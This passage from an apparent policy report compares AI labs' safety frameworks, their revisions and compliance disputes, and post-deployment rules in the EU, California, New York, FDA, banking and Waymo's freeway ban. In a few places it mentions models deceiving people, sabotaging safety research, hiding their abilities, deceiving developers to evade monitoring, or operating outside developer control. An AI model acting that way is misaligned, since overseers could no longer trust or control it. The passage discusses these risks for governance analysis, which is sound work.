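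Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, sets a High and a Critical level for biological and chemical ability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating them from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. OpenAI promises to have safeguards in place before it releases a model at the High level, and also during development at the Critical level. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a companion document on its legal duties and described the framework as still the foundation of its approach.

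Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026. Its "critical capability levels" cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined category for AI research and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the update's extra class of capability levels and stricter security against insiders and well-funded groups, but calls the new governance section thin.

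| | Anthropic 3.4 | OpenAI 2 | Google DeepMind 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompts a new assessment | 3 to 6 months passing; a significantly more capable public model; a riskier internal model | A new frontier model; a major new agent; a large change in how people can use a model | First outside release of a frontier model; later versions with meaningful new abilities |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
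| Who can overrule | The board and a trust must approve in one case | The board | Nobody outside the company |
| What the company publishes | Redacted risk reports, a roadmap of goals, some outside reviews | Test results and reasoning for major releases | Test results for its main models |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated employee who approves releases and receives reports of non-compliance, is close to the accountable reviewer described earlier. The officer and the chief executive make the decisions, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint directors, normally learn of them afterwards. Anthropic needs their approval only when its case depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose the same risks anyway.

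At Anthropic and OpenAI, the person who makes the final decision also runs a business that earns money from the release. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, Google requires an internal body to approve a written safety case before any model goes into broad use. A safety case is an argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. No outsider has a veto at any of the three companies, though each gives someone authority to act.

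### From fixed intervals to judgement

The first versions of these commitments had triggers that staff could calculate using "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. OpenAI (2023) planned new tests each time effective compute doubled, and Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to test after every sixfold increase or every three months of further training.

| Version | Date | What prompted a new assessment |
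|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | September 2023 | 4 times the effective compute, or 3 months of further training |
| OpenAI beta | December 2023 | 2 times the effective compute |
| Google DeepMind 1.0 | May 2024 | 6 times the effective compute, or 3 months of further training |
| Anthropic 2.0 | October 2024 | 4 times the effective compute, or 6 months of improvements after training |
| OpenAI 2 | April 2025 | A new frontier model, agent or kind of access |
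| Google DeepMind 3.0 | September 2025 | First outside release, then meaningful new abilities |
| Anthropic 3.0 | February 2026 | A report every 3 to 6 months, plus updates for much riskier models |

Time limits aside, a hundredfold increase in effective compute would have prompted six rounds of tests under OpenAI's original rule, three under Anthropic's and two under Google's.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it extended the limit to six months. It said the shorter interval had forced staff to test often rather than thoroughly, and that the extra three days had produced better results. This explanation is plausible, but the change raised the average wait for a review from about 45 days to 90. In the same disclosure, Anthropic reported that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's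 full ability, and that tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin its policy called for.

OpenAI moved away from compute because its models now improved often, without a major new training run each time. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it planned automated tests that could keep up with these changes, and deeper studies by experts where needed.

The newer triggers are harder to check from outside, however. An outsider could roughly estimate whether a model had used four times the compute of the last one, but Anthropic determines whether a model is "significantly more capable", so a critic who thinks a review was due has no number to cite.

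### A threshold that Anthropic declared crossed

Anthropic found its threshold for automated research hard to apply, even though it includes a numerical test. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double its normal rate, automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and the trend looks likely to speed up further.

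"Double the rate" means two years' progress in one year. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective scale grows 9-fold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year, not 18-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough on its own, because twice the input need not produce twice the progress.

Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised it again on 8 July. Under the July version, the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes and overall progress stayed level. Anthropic wrote that the threshold was meant to identify the start of rapid self-improvement and had "proven difficult to operationalize".

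In August, Anthropic's public *Risk Report* (2026) said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version that METR read was less definite. It gave a central estimate just under 2 but said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In the policy's example, that rate would multiply effective scale by about 76 in a year, compared with 81 at a factor of 2, a difference too small for anyone to detect when measuring AI progress.

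METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so that other developers wouldn't see it, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

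On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it did not consider the model to have met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. If METR's suspicion about July is right, though, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold at least 118 days after doing so.

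When a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations: when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and when it has not yet matched its competitors' safeguards despite strong evidence that all those with such models have contained the risk. It must also get an outside review whenever it heavily redacts a report on such a model. It plans several large projects, including ambitious security research and central logs of all critical AI development work.

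Three weeks after the filing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had said in April that it could pause even where the policy did not require it. A pause on general release does not necessarily limit what the company does with a model internally, which is where faster research happens.

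### Weaker promises or better ones?

Critics argue that companies tend to relax their commitments when those commitments begin to constrain them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced this commitment with the conditional promises in February 2026, two weeks after the company wrote that it was struggling to rule out that its research threshold had been reached. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change "broke promises that many people relied upon".

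Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their commitments in 2025. On 14 May, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its next security standard had to withstand. Eight days later it activated that standard for the first time, for Claude Opus 4. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reports that OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks in April. OpenAI chose to handle persuasion through usage rules instead. It also reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without them, as long as it announced the change and judged that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the section on safeguards sets no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

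The companies reply, first, that the early thresholds were poorly specified. Anthropic originally required stricter safeguards for any model that could copy itself and survive independently, then concluded that this ability, at the level it had described, did not justify those safeguards. Some of its first tests were placeholders. It also came to regard fixed lists of safeguards as too rigid, since nobody could say years ahead which ones would work. It argued that the main danger at that level was many people getting around the model's safeguards, not theft by an employee.

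Anthropic also replies that if one careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

The reply that thresholds were poorly specified justifies rewriting them, but it can't explain why a company would promise less once a model crosses a well-written one. The reply about competition can explain this, but a company that makes it is openly giving up a promise that was valuable because it didn't depend on what others did. Critics are therefore right that Anthropic's central commitment is weaker, whatever they think of the reason.

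Critics are less convincing when they treat every revision as a retreat. Google added harmful manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its trust the power to demand outside reviews and to approve the reviewers. The forum post that criticised OpenAI's version 2 also described it as much better on the risks of misaligned models inside the company. Although Anthropic narrowed its research threshold in July, it still declared the threshold met in November. A developer could settle many of these arguments by replay, as the retailer did with its refund data. It would apply the old wording to its newest model and publish what that wording would have required.

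### Disputes over whether practice matched the text

The best-known dispute followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and, in doing so, a new California law that bars misleading statements about compliance. Fortune (2026) reported both sides of the dispute. The framework requires special safeguards to stop models with High cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High risk but appeared to have released it without those safeguards.

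OpenAI replied that The Midas Project had misread the framework, but accepted that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards apply only when a model has both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had no definitive test for autonomy, but the model had not shown it in substitute tests, and the company's internal safety group agreed. OpenAI had explained this reading of the framework in the safety report released with the model. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy and should have clarified the rule before the release.

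OpenAI's reading may well reflect what its staff meant when they wrote the clause. But the company applied two standards of proof to the same model. It took precautions on cybersecurity because it could not rule out the ability, but went without them on autonomy because its tests had not demonstrated the ability. An ambiguous rule is also a weaker commitment if the developer can decide what it means when the rule first constrains it. Amending the framework a month earlier would have let outsiders object before the release.

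In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its second risk report that a gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests, had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic then revised its earlier assessment of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. The classifiers had gone live in May 2025, so the gap must have been open in February 2026, when the first risk report described the company's protections. The threshold had worked and the company had promised suitable safeguards, but it did not fully enforce its policy for most of a year. Further capability tests would not have found the gap, but routine checks of the classifiers on live traffic might have.

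METR had a different concern about the February report. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR was criticizing Anthropic's argument, not alleging that Anthropic broke a rule. But the policy asks for a strong argument rather than a fixed list of safeguards, so a weak argument is the closest thing to a breach.

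### Models used inside the company first

A framework that applies only at release does not cover the period when a developer is already using its strongest model internally for coding, experiments and security. The people most exposed to a faulty internal model are the developer's employees, who may rely on it heavily, and outsiders have no way to notice a problem.

Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed publicly. The 30 days start when the company makes that determination rather than when employees begin using the model. If it makes no such determination, the model may not appear in a public report until its release. Even a model that belongs in the regular reports can wait months to appear in one. For example, if a report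 covers models up to 1 June and comes out on 1 July, and the next follows six months later, a model that staff start using on 2 June would first appear on 1 January, seven months later.

Two provisions narrow this gap. Any model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research must appear in the next regular report, and each report must cover internal deployments made since the last one. The August report also has a section on the company's process for reviewing models before internal deployment, and it assesses a model identified only as "Model 2".

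OpenAI's framework covers major agents even if only its own staff use them. Its Critical level matters most here because it requires safeguards during development. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out which safeguards would be adequate. The August announcement about Astra tested that commitment, although its wording, "cannot rule out," falls short of a finding that the model had reached Critical. OpenAI has since released Astra models to the public. In September 2025, Google extended its safety-case reviews to large internal deployments because models that can speed up AI research may pose risks there too (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025).

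METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot external assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It examined the risk that AI agents used within these companies might operate outside their developers' control. The assessment covered a single month, so a model first used internally in April could not have been assessed until a later round.

### The White House Accord

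On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on AI safety. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

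The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four of its goals. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same, but that there is no penalty for missing the date. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

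As of 6 December, more than three weeks before the first deadline, none of the six was publicly known to have met it. Anthropic's policy already provides for part of what the accord asks for, a roughly annual outside check on whether the company followed its own procedures. The companies must hire auditors by the end of December, but the minimum standards for controls are not due until 31 January, so the auditors may have no common standard to audit against for the first month.

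An auditor's value will also depend on its independence and on what it may publish. Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers with a financial interest in the company. METR had extensive access to the company's private data, but the public still could not see most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions.

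## What does the law require after deployment?

The White House accord has no penalties, and a company can amend its own safety framework whenever it likes. Laws are more binding, but as of December 2026 few require companies to keep checking an AI system after release. The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed requirements of this kind, but they will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Medical devices and driverless cars already face stricter rules because regulators in those fields had the power to withhold approval long before the current AI boom.

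### Duties that continue after release

The AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of regulated products such as medical devices, and systems for listed uses such as hiring and education. The retailer's software for ranking job applicants would count as high-risk, but its customer-service assistant would not. For the assistant, the main duty under the Act is to make clear to customers that they are talking to a machine.

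Article 9 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to run risk management as a "continuous iterative process" for as long as the system is in use. The provider has to identify foreseeable risks and any that emerge from use, judge how serious they are, and take measures against them. Dussert argues that a one-off audit cannot satisfy this article, and the wording supports this. But Article 9 sets no interval or threshold, so a provider that updates its risk file once a year could still call the process continuous.

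Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. The original Act required the European Commission to issue a binding template for these plans by February 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, replacing the binding template with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The stated reason was to let providers tailor monitoring to their own organisations. As a result, the provider of the ranking software will choose its own metrics and the values at which it will act.

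Under Article 26, the employer that uses the software must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, which comes close to requiring an accountable reviewer. If the employer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider and its suppliers on the information and technical access the provider needs. A small company that provides a high-risk system could use this article to demand notice of model updates from its suppliers.

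A high-risk system must also pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. For hiring software, the provider carries out this check itself. It must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If the provider retrains the ranking software every quarter within limits that it described in the first assessment, it does not need a new assessment. If it adds a feature that scores video interviews, it probably does. The Act sets this threshold by describing a condition, but the provider decides whether a change meets it.

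### How the EU's timetable slipped

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its high-risk rules were due to apply two years later. The technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would check compliance. The Commission proposed a postponement on 19 November 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The amending law was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, shortly before the old deadline of 2 August, as Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* notes. Until then, companies had to prepare for a deadline that might change.

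| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Template for monitoring plans | 2 February 2026 (binding) | 2 September 2027 (voluntary) |

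The Commission originally proposed a trigger instead of a fixed date. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the rules for listed uses would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or guidance were available, and the rules for products after twelve months. The latest dates were 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that Parliament wanted fixed dates "to ensure predictability and legal certainty" and adopted its position by 569 votes to 45.

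The final law dropped the trigger and made the Commission's latest dates the fixed start dates. If the standards are ready on 1 January 2027, the hiring rules will still start in December, whereas the trigger would have started them in July. If the standards are late again, the EU will need another law to avoid the same problem, as it would have under the Commission's version.

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply stays exempt until its design changes significantly, and selling one unit before that date extends the exemption to every later unit of the same type and model. A provider that first sells its ranking software in November 2027 could therefore go on selling it unchanged for years. If public authorities are the intended users, the exemption ends in August 2030. Most AI products change too often to stay exempt for long, but the provision gives providers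 a reason to avoid redesigns, including ones that would make a system safer.

Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reports, were not part of the postponement and have formally applied since August 2026. In practice they cover almost nothing, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not yet apply and older systems are exempt. The Act's bans on certain practices and its duties for general-purpose models already apply. National authorities also gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that each country must set up its authority before enforcement can begin there.

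### Which incidents companies must report

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a "serious incident" to the national authority. According to the text reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people in several EU countries. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. None of the four published review-loop designs described earlier set a deadline for the response.

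California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses California's definition of an incident but requires developers to report within 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

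When a report is due depends on when the deadline starts as well as how long it is. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes a description of New York's law in which the 72 hours run from the developer's determination that an incident has occurred. Suppose a developer's staff see suspicious logs on 1 March and conclude on 15 March that they show an incident. The report would be due on 18 March under New York's law, but on 16 March under a 15-day limit that started when staff first saw the logs. A 72-hour deadline could therefore fall later than a 15-day one, and New York's rule gives a developer more time if it investigates slowly.

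The definitions determine whether a near miss is reportable. As *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* explains, the EU's definition is based mainly on harm that has happened. Three of the four parts of California's definition also require harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The table assumes that the system falls under the law in each case.

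| Event | EU, Article 73 | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights, but nobody is hurt | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| A model deceives its developer to evade monitoring and materially increases catastrophic risk, but nobody is hurt | Not reportable | Reportable |
| Hospital software ranks a stroke patient as non-urgent, and a nurse catches the error | Not reportable | Not reportable |
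| The nurse misses the error, and the patient dies | Reportable within 10 days | Usually not reportable |

The theft of weights is the most surprising gap, because the danger begins when the thief has the copy, and any injury might come much later. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models partly fills this gap by asking developers to report serious security breaches, including stolen weights, within five days. None of these three laws would have required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025, even if all had been in force. Nobody had yet been hurt, and the concern was a user's plans, not a model that had escaped its developer's control.

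There are good reasons to leave out some near misses. A rule covering every error a nurse caught would overwhelm a small authority with reports, and its staff would respond like any other reviewers with too many alerts. Duplicate reports add to the load, and the Commission's draft guidance tries to limit them. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, companies in sectors with equivalent reporting rules would use Article 73 only for violations of fundamental rights. But a regulator that hears only about injuries cannot act until someone has been hurt. A short list of reportable near misses, starting with the theft of model weights, would add few reports.

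### Changes approved in advance

In the United States, a medical device maker normally needs a new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary clearance within 90 days of its own review time. A company that made four such changes a year, one after another, would have a change under review for about 360 days of the year.

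In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to approve changes to a device before the maker develops them. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan along with the device. In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each one, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release any change that follows it without a new submission.

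A hypothetical program flags possible collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays so that a radiologist looks at those images first. The FDA clears it for X-ray machines from three manufacturers. The plan lets the maker retrain the program to work with other manufacturers' machines, provided that each new version passes a test on 2,000 X-rays kept out of its training, 400 of which show a collapsed lung. The version may wrongly flag at most 5 percent of the other 1,600, and the 95 percent confidence interval for its detection rate must lie entirely above 90 percent.

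In March, a retrained version finds 376 of the 400 collapsed lungs, or 94 percent, with an interval of about 91 to 96 percent. It wrongly flags 64 of the other images, or 4 percent. It passes, so the maker updates the instructions and releases it within days. In June, another version finds 366, or 91.5 percent. The low end of its interval is about 88 percent, so the maker may not release it under the plan. In September, hospitals ask to use the program on children. The plan covers only adults, so the maker has to go back to the FDA.

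The plan shortens the wait for an update by months and sets the threshold before the maker has spent money on a version it wants to pass. By contrast, the dispute between OpenAI and The Midas Project over what a safeguard rule meant came after the model was released.

But the maker runs the tests itself, and the FDA may not examine the records until an inspection. The test also gets weaker with use. If developers try version after version on the same 2,000 images, they will eventually find a version that suits those images without being better on new patients. And a plan can only cover changes that someone foresaw, which is manageable for a program with one task but much harder for a general-purpose assistant whose users keep finding new uses for it.

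### Bank models and a rule nobody can enforce

US bank regulators expect banks to keep checking their models after deployment. The main text on this used to be a 2011 letter, SR 11-7, which many articles on AI governance still cite. On 17 April 2026, three agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) confirms that they rescinded the earlier guidance.

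The new guidance describes a sensible cycle of testing and correction. A bank validates a model before first use, or limits its use if the bank urgently needs it before validation. It then compares the model's predictions with what happened. If a model predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default and 290 do, the bank should ask whether the economy changed or the model was wrong, and may have to recalibrate or rebuild the model. The people who challenge the model need expertise, independence and enough standing to get it changed. NASA's safety offices lacked much of that independence and standing before the loss of *Columbia*.

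The old letter called for a review of every model at least once a year. The new one lets the timing depend on the model's purpose, how often it changes and how much the bank relies on it. Banks could use this flexibility to focus on the models that most need review, but they could also use it to review less. A supervisor can no longer criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though it can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

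The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers a bank's statistical credit model but not an assistant that rewrites its own plan for each customer. The agencies say a bank's own risk management should cover whatever the guidance leaves out, and CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reports that they plan to ask for information on generative and agentic AI. Waiting may well produce better rules, but in the meantime the models that change fastest have the least specific guidance.

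### The order that took Waymo off California's freeways

On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, six days after the first incident, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, finding that they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

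The DMV could act this quickly, without winning a court case or waiting for a new law, because Waymo needs its permission to operate. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the agency restricted Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing.

The permits also made a narrow response possible, because California's regulators approve parts of a driverless service separately. For example, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an updated passenger safety plan after the DMV had approved a larger service area and a new vehicle. The DMV could therefore withdraw approval for freeways without affecting city streets. A regulator whose only option is a complete shutdown may hesitate to use it. California has ordered a complete shutdown before. According to a California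 State Assembly background paper, Cruise lost its permits both to deploy cars and to test them without a driver.

The evidence was also unusually clear, because anyone on the road can see a car in a construction zone, whereas nobody outside a company sees its assistant pay a false refund. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports that Waymo had already stopped freeway rides earlier in the year and filed a recall after 13 work-zone incidents in April and May. The DMV concluded that these earlier fixes had not worked.

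The six days look less impressive given that history, because California took more than six months after the April incidents to impose a restriction and relied in the meantime on a company fix that failed. The DMV has now shifted the burden of proof to Waymo, which must show that its cars reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they can return. The agency has given no date for their return.

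Waymo's best defence is its overall safety. In November 2026, Fortune reported on the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. Nobody was hurt on Route 101, and passengers who switch to human drivers could end up less safe. But an average over all roads can hide a fault in one rare situation, just as Anthropic's average error rates hid the faults in Claude. If Waymo's cars are safer overall, that is a reason to keep the ban narrow and fix the fault quickly. The DMV's order at least keeps the ban narrow.

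Few AI systems need a permit that a regulator can restrict in this way. The EU's AI Office, which supervises some systems built on general-purpose models, can order changes and impose fines, but it must send a company its preliminary findings before it formally declares a breach. If a national authority asks the Office to look into a company, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. In the United States, the three main proposals in Congress to let a federal regulator block dangerous models (the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act) have not become law.

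### Keeping the rules themselves up to date

Legislatures can shorten governance lag by letting another body update a law's details. The EU does this through delegated acts, which the Commission can use to change specified parts of the AI Act, including the compute threshold for general-purpose models and the list of high-risk uses. Parliament and the EU's governments then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. That is shorter than the 247 days the postponement took, but it doesn't include the time the Commission needs to draft the change. In New York, the amended RAISE Act gives broad rulemaking power to the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

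A review clause requires someone to check whether a rule still fits. Under Article 112, the Commission must consider every year whether the Act's list of banned practices needs to change. The July 2026 amendment cites this clause in explaining a new ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The Commission cannot extend the list by delegated act, so the ban required a full law, and lawmakers added it to the pending legislation on the postponement. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, 28 months after the Act entered into force. SB 53 has a weaker clause. Starting in 2027, a state department must advise each year whether the law's definitions need updating, but the legislature is free to ignore the advice.

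An expiry date is stronger, because the rule disappears unless someone renews it. But a useful rule can lapse because lawmakers are busy or deadlocked. In September 2025, a US law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks expired during a budget dispute, and Congress later revived it temporarily. The EU avoids that risk with the Commission's delegated powers, which run for five years and then renew automatically unless Parliament or the governments object. However, automatic renewal puts much less pressure on anyone to ask whether a power is still needed.

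Rules that are easy to change also have drawbacks. A company that spends two years building a compliance system wants the rule to still be in force when it finishes, which is why Parliament preferred fixed dates. Delegated acts also raise a democratic objection, because voters can remove legislators but have little control over the officials who draft the acts. Companies with specialist lobbyists may also find those officials easier to influence than a parliament. EU law partly answers this objection by limiting delegated acts to "non-essential elements" and letting either Parliament or the governments revoke the power to adopt them at any time.

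Leaving a rule alone is not automatically more democratic than changing it, because of the policy drift Hacker described. No legislator voted for the EU's compute threshold to cover as many models as it now does. A legislature could reduce both problems by writing a threshold's purpose into the law and letting officials set the number. Companies could then predict which way the number would move, though not its exact value, and a court could strike down a number that defeated the purpose.
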